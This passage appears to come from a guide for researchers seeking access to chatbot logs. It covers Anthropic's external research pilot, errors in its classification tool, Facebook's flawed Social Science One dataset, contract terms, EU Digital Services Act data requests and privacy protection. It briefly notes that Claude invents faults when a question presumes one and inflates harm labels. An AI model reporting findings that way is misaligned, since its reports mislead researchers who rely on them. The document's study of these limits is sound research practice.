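| Share of groups Anthropic edited or removed | 1.9% | 3.33% | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |

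The last two rows cover only the answers to open questions, which Anthropic's staff read one group at a time. They kept most descriptions of misuse but cut those that revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and gave a brief reason for each cut. Oxford's percentages exclude one question because Anthropic removed all its results, strongly suspecting that poor wording had produced misleading categories.

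The groups then had about 60 days to analyze the results and send a first write-up to Anthropic. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method. When Anthropic reported on the pilot in August, Oxford and METR were still writing up their work. Anthropic has published the exact results that all three groups received, so other researchers can reanalyze them.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the Stanford study in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They asked 17 questions about 249,834 conversations and received 891 groups. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved work that affected other people or was hard to undo, such as legal drafting. They acknowledge that, without the conversations themselves, they could not analyze individual findings in depth or see how a conversation developed.

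Shao and colleagues write that the conversations Anthropic removed, fewer than 5% of the total, did not comply with its usage policies. A reader could conclude that the remaining sample contains no misuse, but Anthropic says it left most of the misuse in. The difference may not change the main findings, but anyone using the data to study harmful requests would need to know which account is right.

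### Errors that nobody can look up

Anthropic warns its partners that if a question assumes there is something to find, Claude will report something even when there is nothing. For example, if a team asks, "What did the chatbot do wrong when the user was upset?", Claude will name a fault in every conversation, including those where the chatbot answered well and those where nobody was upset. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable", or first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

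The descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. The tool instructs Claude to prefer labels that clearly describe harmful behavior, and Claude already tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A group's label can also be based on its most alarming conversations, so the typical conversation may be milder than the label suggests.

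Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for each new version would have made the outside studies unworkable. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the actual text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's real traffic, so some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

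The Stanford tests show how little assurance this method gives. Shao and colleagues labeled ten WildChat conversations for each question, and the model's answers initially matched their labels 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until the answers matched on all the sampled conversations. But a classifier that is right only 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts, even on conversations it had never seen. Rewriting the questions to fit the same ten conversations makes a perfect score even weaker evidence.

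They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread over the available categories. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. Four of their main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores show that none of the four put every conversation into one category, but they don't measure accuracy, since a model that picked answers at random would score close to 1.

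A classifier's errors matter more when the problem is rare. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 250 of 250,000 conversations, or 0.1%, and the classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Acceptable answer | 2,498 | 247,252 | 249,750 |
| Total | 2,723 | 247,277 | 250,000 |

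The team would receive a figure of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. Anyone who read 50 of the flagged conversations would notice the problem within an hour. A team that sees only the total could publish the figure in good faith, and the company could then dismiss it by pointing to its own warnings about the tool. The company could dismiss an accurate criticism in the same way if nobody could check the tool's errors.

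METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers a partial answer to this problem. It describes a similar method, which a researcher tried on 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff. In the pilot, Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. If some of the invented team's donors shared their histories from the same chatbot, the team could likewise run its questions on those conversations, read the text, and measure how often the classifier was wrong. Donors are not typical users, but their conversations come from the right product, and the team already has permission to read them.

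### Social Science One and the missing half

Facebook's experience shows what can go wrong when a company prepares a dataset for others. In April 2018, shortly after the news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced Social Science One. It would negotiate with Facebook about what data to release. Charitable foundations would fund the research, and academics whose applications succeeded could publish without Facebook's approval.

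The main dataset covered web links that people had shared on Facebook. King and Persily expected to make it available in about two months, but it took about twenty. Facebook's lawyers and engineers had to work out what the company could release without exposing users. In 2019, the foundations threatened to withdraw because researchers were still waiting for the data. The full dataset, released in February 2020, covered about 38 million links. It showed how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each one, broken down by characteristics such as age, gender and country.

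To protect users, Facebook added random noise to the counts using differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one person's actions from the published numbers. If 40 older women in one country clicked on a link and the noise typically moved a count up or down by 50, the published count might be 93, or even minus 12. Counts for small groups may therefore be worthless, but the errors largely cancel out over thousands of links, so large totals remain useful.

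Noise also weakens the relationships researchers measure. If they use a noisy count to predict something else, a standard regression shrinks the slope to V/(V + N) of its true size, where V is the variance of the true counts and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, the estimated slope is half the true one. Researchers can correct for this if the company tells them how much noise it added, and King and Georgina Evans later published a method.

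The researchers did not know about one error in the dataset, so they could not correct for it. In September 2021, The New York Times and The Washington Post reported that the dataset had left out about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had included only people whose political leanings it could detect from their activity, and it blamed a technical mistake for the omission. The omission could bias results because people who engage with politics probably see and share different links from people who don't. If 10% of the political half and 2% of the others had clicked on a certain story, the true rate would be 6%, but the dataset would show 10%.

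Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the dataset with Facebook's separate report on its most widely viewed content. By then the dataset had been out for more than a year and a half, and other researchers had based work on it. Neither the academic committee nor the privacy checks had caught the gap, because neither had an independent total to compare with Facebook's.

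The invented team should therefore check that the data are complete before analyzing them. It should ask the company how many conversations took place in the period and how many remained after each exclusion, such as business accounts, opted-out users and deleted chats. It should then compare these counts with a source that does not depend on the same software. Suppose donors have given the team 33,000 conversations from the period. With the donors' permission, the company could check how many of these are in the pool from which it draws its sample. If it finds only 17,000, and the donors' settings do not explain the difference, the team will know before publishing that the pool is missing conversations.

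### The contract, clause by clause

Anthropic has described its agreements with the three groups but has not published their text, so the invented team has no complete agreement to copy. The table lists wording the team should refuse and what it should request instead.

| Clause | A bad version | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | "The parties will agree on suitable topics." | The team's questions appear in a dated annex. The company may refuse one only on listed grounds and in writing. |
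| Data description | "The company provides the data as is." | A signed account of whom the data cover, with counts before and after each exclusion, and a duty to report later errors. |
| Review | "The company may review the manuscript and request changes." | One review on listed grounds, lasting at most 30 days. Silence counts as approval, and a named outsider settles disputes. |
| Publication | "Publication requires the company's written consent." | The team may publish any result, and the contract itself, after the review period. |
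| Retention | "The researchers will delete all data when the project ends." | The team keeps its totals and code. The company keeps what it needs to repeat the analysis for a stated period. |
| Replication | "Only the named researchers may use the data." | The team may release its questions and totals, and a second team may ask the company to run the study again. |
| Termination | "The company may end this agreement at any time." | The company may end it only for a serious breach or a legal order. The team can publish what it already has. |
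| Liability | "The university will cover any loss arising from the research." | Each side pays for its own breaches, up to a fixed limit. Honest criticism never counts as a loss. |
| Costs | "The company will provide reasonable support." | A list of what the company pays for, including reruns to fix mistakes, whatever the results show. |

The pilot is a good precedent for the *choice of questions*, because the outside groups designed their own studies. But Anthropic chose the groups, and a company can influence which questions get asked by choosing who asks them. The invented team should also secure at least a second round of questions. The first results will probably reveal a badly worded question or an unexpected pattern, which the team could not follow up on without another round.

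Both sides should agree on the wording of the *data description*, which should then become the paragraph on data in the published paper. This would have prevented the conflicting accounts of what Anthropic removed and the confusion between messages and conversations in OpenAI's study. A research contract that supplies the data "as is", a common commercial term that makes the buyer bear the risk of defects, would leave the team with no claim on the company if half the users turned out to be missing.

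Anthropic limited its review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Privacy is a good reason for a company to inspect a paper, but confidentiality is riskier because a contract can treat all the company's unpublished information as confidential, including the finding that its chatbot gives dangerous answers. The team should agree to keep secret only specific information listed before it receives any data, and the contract should say that results are never confidential.

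A right to review for accuracy can also cover almost anything, since a company that dislikes a conclusion will usually think it is inaccurate. Anthropic says it used this right to check how the groups described the method, the tool and the data, and that the conclusions remained the groups' own. The contract should set the same limit and give the authors the final decision on any correction. Anthropic gave its partners about 60 days to produce a first write-up, but its account of the pilot mentions no deadline for its own review. Without a deadline, a company can delay a paper until its next model comes out and then call the findings outdated.

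The right to publish should cover dull results as well as damaging ones. If companies release only studies that found something interesting, readers will get a distorted picture even if every paper is honest. The hypothetical team should also be free to report that the company refused a question or ended the project. Anthropic says its partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for the company, and the team should insist that its contract say so explicitly.

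*Retention* of user data makes research easier to check but puts users' privacy at risk. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) analyzed conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot after Microsoft's ethics and privacy teams had reviewed the work. Once the researchers had built, tested and applied their classifiers, they deleted the underlying user data and kept only the classifiers' outputs. This protected users, but if someone later finds a fault in a classifier, nobody can rerun it on the same conversations. A company could instead keep a list of the sampled conversations for two years, without making extra copies of the text. Any chats that users deleted in the meantime would be left out of a rerun, and the company would report how many were missing.

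*Replication* may be possible for only some parts of a study. Phang and colleagues put the instructions for their classifiers online, so other researchers can apply them to different conversations. Anthropic released its partners' results, so others can check the calculations, but not whether Claude classified the conversations correctly. Even the company cannot reproduce the groups exactly, because they differ each time the tool runs on the same data. Tallies of predefined answers should be easier to compare, and Anthropic recommends them for measuring how common something is.

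In the Stanford paper, Shao and colleagues found that users actively tried to put things right in 78.7% of conversations with some friction, such as a misunderstanding. This figure is rough because they calculated it from open descriptions that they had sorted by hand. A second team could ask the same question with a fixed list of answers and see whether the result holds. An agreement that gives researchers anything more detailed than totals needs stricter terms. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella plan to let other academics apply for part of their donated data under an agreement that forbids re-identification, redistribution and commercial use.

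A *termination* clause should also cover a company's failure to deliver the data. Social Science One's researchers and funders waited well over a year for the full dataset, and a delay that long could end a doctoral project or one funded by a three-year grant. The team should ask for a delivery date, and for the right to leave and to explain why if the company misses it. The agreement should also stay in force if the employees who supported the project leave or the company changes hands.

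The team should accept liability for its own misconduct, such as a researcher trying to identify a user, but not for a leak from the company's computers or a fall in the company's share price after publication. Many US state universities cannot legally promise to cover another party's losses without limit, so the team should involve the university's lawyers early. A junior researcher benefits more from the company's promise not to sue over good-faith research than from any financial limit on liability.

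Computing is a small part of the *costs*. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the tool on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, 250,000 conversations would have cost about $122, though a study with 17 questions would cost more. The larger expense is staff time for preparing questions, reviewing privacy and reading every description, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding to run. The company paid for all the runs on Claude conversations and, when necessary, for its partners' tests on WildChat. The paper should at least say who paid for what, though that doesn't settle whether a study can be independent when the company supplies both the data and the computing.

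A university team negotiating with a large company will not get everything on this list. The invented team could accept a slower schedule, a narrower sample or a lower limit on the company's liability. It should not sign without the right to publish, which it needs in order to report a bad result, and a full description of the data, which it needs in order to know whether a good result is true. If the company refuses either, the team should keep working with donated histories and find out whether the law gives it another way to get the data.

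## Requesting data under the EU Digital Services Act

If the company rejects the team's terms, the team may still be able to get the data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40 lets researchers obtain data from the largest online services without the company's agreement. ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot designated as one of these services, and its duties under Article 40 have not started yet.

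Before the EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, researchers depended on data that companies chose to share, such as Facebook's flawed dataset of web links. Companies could easily withdraw this voluntary access, as Twitter and Meta did over the next two years. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its programming interface, which researchers had used to collect posts, and asked $42,000 a month or more for large volumes. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

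### Public data and non-public data

Article 40 covers only online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". It gives researchers two routes to data, set out in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

Under Article 40(12), researchers can get data that is publicly accessible on the service. They apply directly to the company and don't need a university post, so staff of nonprofit groups can also apply. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. Under the law, these risks include illegal content, harm to elections, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

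The public route suits social networks better than chatbots, because very little of what people do on ChatGPT is public. A researcher could perhaps use it to collect conversations that users have shared, but a legal right to collect them would not show whether those users expected to be studied.

The hypothetical team would need to apply under Article 40(4), which covers non-public data and is open only to vetted researchers. They must belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, which decides whether to send the company a legally binding request.

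### How a vetted request works

The rules for the second route are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law usually called the delegated act. It took effect on 29 October 2025. Together with Article 40, it sets up the following procedure:

1. The company publishes a catalogue of the data it holds and suggests how researchers could access each kind. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers may ask for data it leaves out.
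2. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. If they choose their own, it makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
3. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision. Within 80 working days of the application, it must either send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
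4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
5. The company provides access by the date in the request, along with documents that explain the data, such as codebooks and records of changes.

The company can ask for changes to the request on only two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data, for example because the data do not exist or are encrypted. The second is that giving access would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to meet the request. The European Commission explains in the delegated act that commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal but can justify stricter conditions of access. The company can also ask for mediation, but the regulator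 does not have to take part and keeps the final decision.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, would decide a request for ChatGPT data because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin. The table combines the seven criteria in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* with the evidence regulators should look for under the delegated act.

| What researchers must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| They belong to a research organization | Employment contracts or similar documents for every researcher |
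| They are independent of commercial interests | A signed declaration, for example |
| They have disclosed their funding | The funder, the amount, and how long the funding lasts |
| They can keep the data secure and confidential | A description of the risks and safeguards, perhaps with a letter from the university |
| They need this data, for this period | Reasons for each kind of data, and for not using another source |
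| The research concerns systemic risks in the EU, or measures against them | A link to a risk listed in the law |
| They will publish the results free of charge | A commitment to do so within a reasonable time |

The list does not include ethics committee approval or user consent. For personal data, the regulator checks that the researchers' legal basis under the GDPR is a task in the public interest or a "legitimate interest". For special-category data, the researchers must also rely on substantial public interest or scientific research. Vetted researchers can therefore lawfully read the messages of people who never agreed to take part. The hypothetical team should still ask its own ethics committee to review the study, because the regulator decides only whether the request is lawful.

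Universities outside the EU can apparently also apply. The delegated act provides for transfers of personal data to other countries, and Coimisiún na Meán accepts direct applications. But a US team would have to study risks in the EU, and the transfer would need its own legal safeguards.

### ChatGPT's designation

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had placed an AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier. OpenAI had declared an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that ChatGPT had already passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, well above the threshold for designation, while lawyers were still debating whether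 it could count as a search engine.

Nobody can use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT data until OpenAI's new duties start, and news outlets have given different dates for that. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December 2026.

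OpenAI had about two months and ten days after notification to ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation, a period that would have ended in mid-November. No challenge had become public by early December, though the court can take some weeks to publish a new case. Other companies have had little success with such challenges. In November 2025 the court dismissed Amazon's case against the designation of its online store (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025).

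### Do the rules reach ordinary chats?

Most of the conversations the hypothetical team wants to study are not searches. A user who writes that they cannot go on is unlikely to be looking for a website, and ChatGPT may answer without searching the web. OpenAI's model searched for only 14% of the opening prompts that Amani and colleagues tested, though the app may behave differently. If Article 40 covers only conversations that include a search, researchers could lose access to most ChatGPT conversations, and probably to an even larger share of those about distress.

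The European Commission has not settled whether ChatGPT's classification as a search engine covers the whole product or only search and whatever supports it. In its announcement, the Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", and therefore as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. It adds that it can now investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". A lawyer could read that wording as supporting either interpretation.

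Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. The user numbers support this reading because OpenAI counted only people who used search. The DSA's definition supports it too, because a search engine must let people search, in principle, all websites, and a chatbot doesn't do that when it comforts someone using what it learned in training.

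The Commission has also designated only part of a service before. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting posts to followers, which had 51.7 million monthly EU users. It left out WhatsApp's private messages. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), Snapchat's designation also covers its social network but not its messaging service. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, the designation would cover search but not ordinary chats.

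Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless see a case for the broad view. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Under Article 34, a designated company must assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be a related system of the search engine. The vetted route exists for studying these same risks, so if OpenAI has to assess what the chat function does to users' mental well-being, researchers have a good argument that they may request data about it. Article 34 also covers risks from how people use a service, which could include confiding in a search engine about suicide.

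The comparison with WhatsApp is also weaker than it looks. WhatsApp messages are between people and are encrypted so the company cannot read them, while ChatGPT chats are between a user and OpenAI's own product. WhatsApp users open Channels in a separate part of the app, but ChatGPT can search the web halfway through a conversation without being asked. If someone discusses their depression for 39 messages and ChatGPT looks up a helpline at the fortieth, it would be strange to give researchers only the fortieth. Even under the narrow view, the earlier messages would be relevant because they affect what ChatGPT searches for and how it presents the results.

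Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* reasonably treats the question as open. The broad view fits the purpose of Article 34 better, but OpenAI has a serious argument against it based on the earlier designations. Coimisiún na Meán may have to choose between the two views when it receives the first request for ordinary chats, and a court could overrule it.

A request that succeeds on this point could still run into a dispute about what "data" means, because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies take advantage of this by treating data as anonymized totals in ready-made datasets. The delegated act gives broader examples, including histories of what individual users saw and did, comments, results of tests on new features, and records of how a company moderates content. The list does not include private conversations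 with a chatbot, but the Commission presents it as current examples that may change.

### Chatbots that remain outside

ChatGPT joined Google Search and Microsoft's Bing as the only designated search engines. Peers (2026), who tracks the law's development in *Digital Services Act*, found in mid-October that the Commission had not changed its list since August. Article 40 therefore does not cover Claude, Character.AI, Replika or Google's separate Gemini app.

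Some chatbots fall far short of the 45 million monthly EU users needed to qualify. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* estimates that its chatbot, Duck.ai, had about 0.6 million in June 2026. A companion app that only talks to its users may be neither a search engine nor an online platform, however popular it becomes. Character.AI has a better claim to be a platform, since its users publish characters for others to talk to, but it would still need to meet the user threshold. That threshold excludes small companion apps, even though they can seriously harm the people who depend on them.

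The Digital Services Act applies more easily to AI features that are part of a designated service. The Commission was able to open an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026 because X was already designated. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, are also part of a designated search engine.

### The first year of requests

On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data to study how paid influencers and live streams might have boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's own research tool did not reliably supply, and for non-public data such as user reports and internal moderation guidelines. They sent the application to the Dutch regulator, which passed it to its Irish counterpart, Coimisiún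 na Meán. The Irish regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026.

Goanta and Iamnitchi explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers had not said enough about their independence, their security measures, why they needed the data for the chosen period, or how they would publish without exposing personal data. They also failed to prove that they worked for a university. Both were full-time university employees, but their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages Coimisiún na Meán accepts.

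Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the outcome. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had written something like a grant application when they needed to prepare a legal case. The Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also say they applied too soon, before regulators had published much guidance.

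The process may be difficult even for well-prepared teams, since most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has to decide most of the requests. It expects so many applications that it encourages EU researchers to apply through their own country's regulator. It also tells them to check first whether public data would be enough.

Researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Eight applications are too few to show much about how regulators decide, and a withdrawal is not a refusal. Approval rates for each platform would be more useful, but readers cannot calculate them from the public portal, because regulators must publish an overview there of each request they send to a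 company but need not list the applications they reject.

At least one request seems to have succeeded. Vermeulen and Lemoine reported in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites. This suggests that Article 40 can cover generated answers when they are part of a search engine. But this is a limited precedent for the hypothetical team, because studying clicks does not require reading private conversations.

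The Commission's enforcement has concentrated on public data. On 5 December 2025 it issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered breaches concerning X's advertising archive and paid blue checkmarks.

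Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, its parent company and Elon Musk each appealed on 16 February 2026. Amazon waited more than two years for its judgment, so the court may not rule on X before 2028. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress on researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to such data. None of these cases shows what would happen to a company that resisted a regulator's request for private data.

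### An example request

Suppose the invented team applies in the first week of January 2027 to study whether ChatGPT gives distressed users more dangerous answers later in a conversation. The team names serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, which is one of the risks the law lists. It also wants to assess a measure against that risk, the safeguards OpenAI uses when someone mentions suicide.

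The team must then show that it is requesting only the data it needs. It could present the data in four layers, from least to most private, and explain why the first three would not be enough.

| Data requested | What the team would learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Records of changes to the safeguards, and the results of OpenAI's tests | When the safeguards changed and how well OpenAI thought they worked | How the chatbot answers real users |
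| Monthly totals of conversations flagged for distress, by length and by whether a search took place | How often OpenAI's software detects distress | Whether the software is right |
| A coded record of each sampled conversation, without text | When distress appeared, which model answered, and whether it suggested a helpline | Whether the rest of the answer was dangerous |
| The text of a limited sample | Whether the answers were dangerous and the codes correct | The user's other conversations |

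A calculation can justify the size of the sample. Suppose donated histories suggest that 5% of answers to distressed users are dangerous early in a conversation, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 8% after the fortieth message. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of conversations needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

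The team therefore needs about 2,110 conversations, each from a different user, and has no reason to ask for a million. It should request half in which the user expresses distress early on and half in which the user does so after the fortieth message. A difference in the rate of dangerous answers between the groups would not prove that conversation length causes them, because people who write more than 40 messages may differ from those who stop sooner.

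The request could leave out account names, exact dates, locations, images and memory entries. It could also exclude users under 18, although research on minors, whom the DSA specifically protects, would then be left to a later study. Without the user's history, the team would miss answers that are dangerous only for that person, like those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in health advice. The team should report this limitation when it publishes.

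As a safeguard, the team could offer to read the text only in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it could take away codes and totals but not messages. The delegated act allows regulators to require such an environment. It also prevents the company from restricting the researchers' analytical tools unless the regulator's request includes the restriction. The team could therefore run its own classifier inside the environment and read the conversations the classifier flagged, which Anthropic's partners could not do. The application should include a data protection impact assessment and a letter from the university confirming that the safeguards are in place.

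OpenAI would probably raise privacy first. The concern is reasonable, because the people in the sample wrote about suicide without expecting a stranger to read it. Privacy as such is not one of the two grounds on which a company can ask for changes, though OpenAI might argue that users' chats are confidential information. The regulator has to consider privacy anyway when it assesses the application, and it can consult the data protection authority. The team's best answer is that it tried each layer of less private data first and can explain why each falls short. If the regulator is still not satisfied, the team could propose that readers see only the ten messages before each answer and open the rest only when they cannot judge the answer without them.

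*Trade secrets* are a more promising objection for the company. OpenAI could say that its safeguard records would show competitors how the safeguards work, or help people get around them. The team does not need the software's code, its hidden instructions or the exact score at which it flags a message. It could study the detailed records inside the secure environment and agree not to publish anything that would help someone defeat a safeguard. Evidence that the safeguards fail should not count as a trade secret, and the team should ask the regulator to state this in the request.

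OpenAI might also say that it does not have the data because it has never labeled conversations for distress as the team describes it. However, its study with MIT shows that it can run such classifiers at scale. Without suitable labels from OpenAI, the team could test its own classifier on its donated histories and then apply it to a random pool of conversations inside the secure environment. The software would process more conversations, but researchers would still read only the sample.

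The last likely objection is that ordinary chats fall outside the designation. The team should therefore split its request into two parts, one for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web and one for those in which it didn't. The team would need about 4,220 conversations in total to make the same comparison in each part. If the regulator or a court rejected the second part, the first could still go ahead, but the team would have to limit its conclusions to conversations that included a search.

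Without delays, the regulator would decide by about the end of April 2027. If OpenAI asked for changes, the dispute could take another month, and mediation or a lawsuit could take much longer. The team should continue its donation study in the meantime. It should also keep its application up to date, since OpenAI may have replaced the model by the time the data arrive.

### Britain and the United States

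The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Until ministers make those regulations, researchers cannot use the Act to request anything. The regulations could apply only to services covered by the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023 mainly for search services and for services where users can see each other's content. A chatbot that searches the web can fall under that law, but one that only talks privately to its user is less clearly covered, so the UK could face the same question about whether ordinary chats are included.

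The United States has no federal law like Article 40. The best-known proposal is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2021 and again in 2023. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed researchers' proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data for the approved ones. Both versions expired without a vote by the full Senate. They were also written for social media, so Congress would need to change the definitions before a similar law could reliably cover a chatbot. For now, an American team that wants a company's logs without its agreement would have to study the chatbot's European users and apply in Dublin.

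## Protecting the people in the data, from storage to publication

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced account names with numbers, but each person's searches over three months carried the same number. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, from searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. She confirmed that the searches were hers.

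Her other searches included "numb fingers" and "60 single men". She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, so a stranger who identified her from the list could still have been wrong about her health. AOL took the file down and apologized, but people had already copied it.

### Why removing names is not enough

Arnold's searches identified her only in combination. Chat logs make this kind of identification easier because people explain their circumstances to a chatbot in full sentences. Suppose a donor to the invented team's study mentions living in a town of 12,000 adults, working as a nurse and having twins. If one adult in 60 there is a nurse, 200 people match the first two details. If one nurse in 50 has twins, only four match all three, and almost any further detail could single out the donor.

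A reader can also infer things the donor never wrote. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew an average of 411 inferences about each participant from 208 messages. Participants rated 77% of the inferences they reviewed as accurate, but they had chosen about half of the reviewed inferences themselves, so the percentage may not hold for the rest. Anyone who obtained a log could run a similar tool on it, and the person described would have no chance to correct the mistakes.

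### How much personal information the datasets contain

*Trust No Bot* used a commercial detector to look for personal details in English conversations from WildChat, whose creators had already run a rule-based program to remove them. The detector still found some in more than 70% of users' queries. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic outside the detector's categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The 70% figure probably overstates the danger, because the detector also counted organizations, names in stories and some fragments of code. But it also flagged a real passport number. Personal details appeared in about half the translation requests, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and documents.

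*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that these researchers alerted WildChat's creators, who took steps to remove more of the sensitive material. Their changes could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Personal details also led to the withdrawal of ShareGPT, according to Tran and colleagues. The detector used for *Trust No Bot* found roughly the same mix of personal details in ShareGPT as in WildChat, so people who choose to share a conversation evidently don't always check what it contains.

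Newer figures come from donated histories. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in about a third of messages. It appeared throughout people's histories, so deleting the earliest conversations would not remove it. Karnam and colleagues found locations in 12.9% of turns, information about family or friends in 12.8% and health information in 11.7%. When people used ChatGPT as a companion, they revealed something personal in more than 35% of turns, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an assistant or adviser. These studies used different units and categories, so they cannot show whether people now disclose more than they did in 2023. They do suggest that a study of distress will collect some of the most revealing conversations.

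### From the donor's computer to the deletion date

The best protection is to collect less. Monteiro and colleagues processed at most 100 recent conversations per person and no more than four of the user's messages from each, taken from the beginning and end. They did this mainly to save time and money, but it also meant that less text left the study's website. The researchers never collected the raw histories, and participants chose which inferences to discuss with them. The hypothetical team can't skip the middle of a conversation, because it is studying what happens after the fortieth message. It could instead collect only the conversations that mention distress, plus a count of the others.

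The next step is to *filter before upload*, on the donor's own computer, so that the university never receives the details the software removes. Some filters drop every conversation they flag. Amani and colleagues did this before sending ChatGPT users' opening prompts to other companies' models, and several of them then read all 1,000 remaining prompts to look for anything the software had missed. This worked because each prompt was a single message. If a third of messages contain personal information, few conversations of 40 messages would pass such a filter, and those that did would reveal the least about people's lives.

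For long conversations, replacing identifiers is better than dropping the text. If software changes "Maria" to "Sister 1" everywhere in a donor's file, a reader can still follow a quarrel over several months. The software can also shift all of a donor's dates by the same number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps their order and the gaps between them. The list linking donors to their files belongs on a separate system.

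Automatic removal works best on personal details with a predictable form, such as email addresses. The rule-based program that cleaned WildChat often missed details typed in an unusual format. The invented examples below show what a typical filter might do.

| What the user writes | What the filter probably removes | What could still identify someone |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Dana Reyes, call me on 555-0142." | The name and number | Nothing in this message |
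| "its dana r3yes from the bakery on mill st" | Perhaps only the street | The misspelled name and the workplace |
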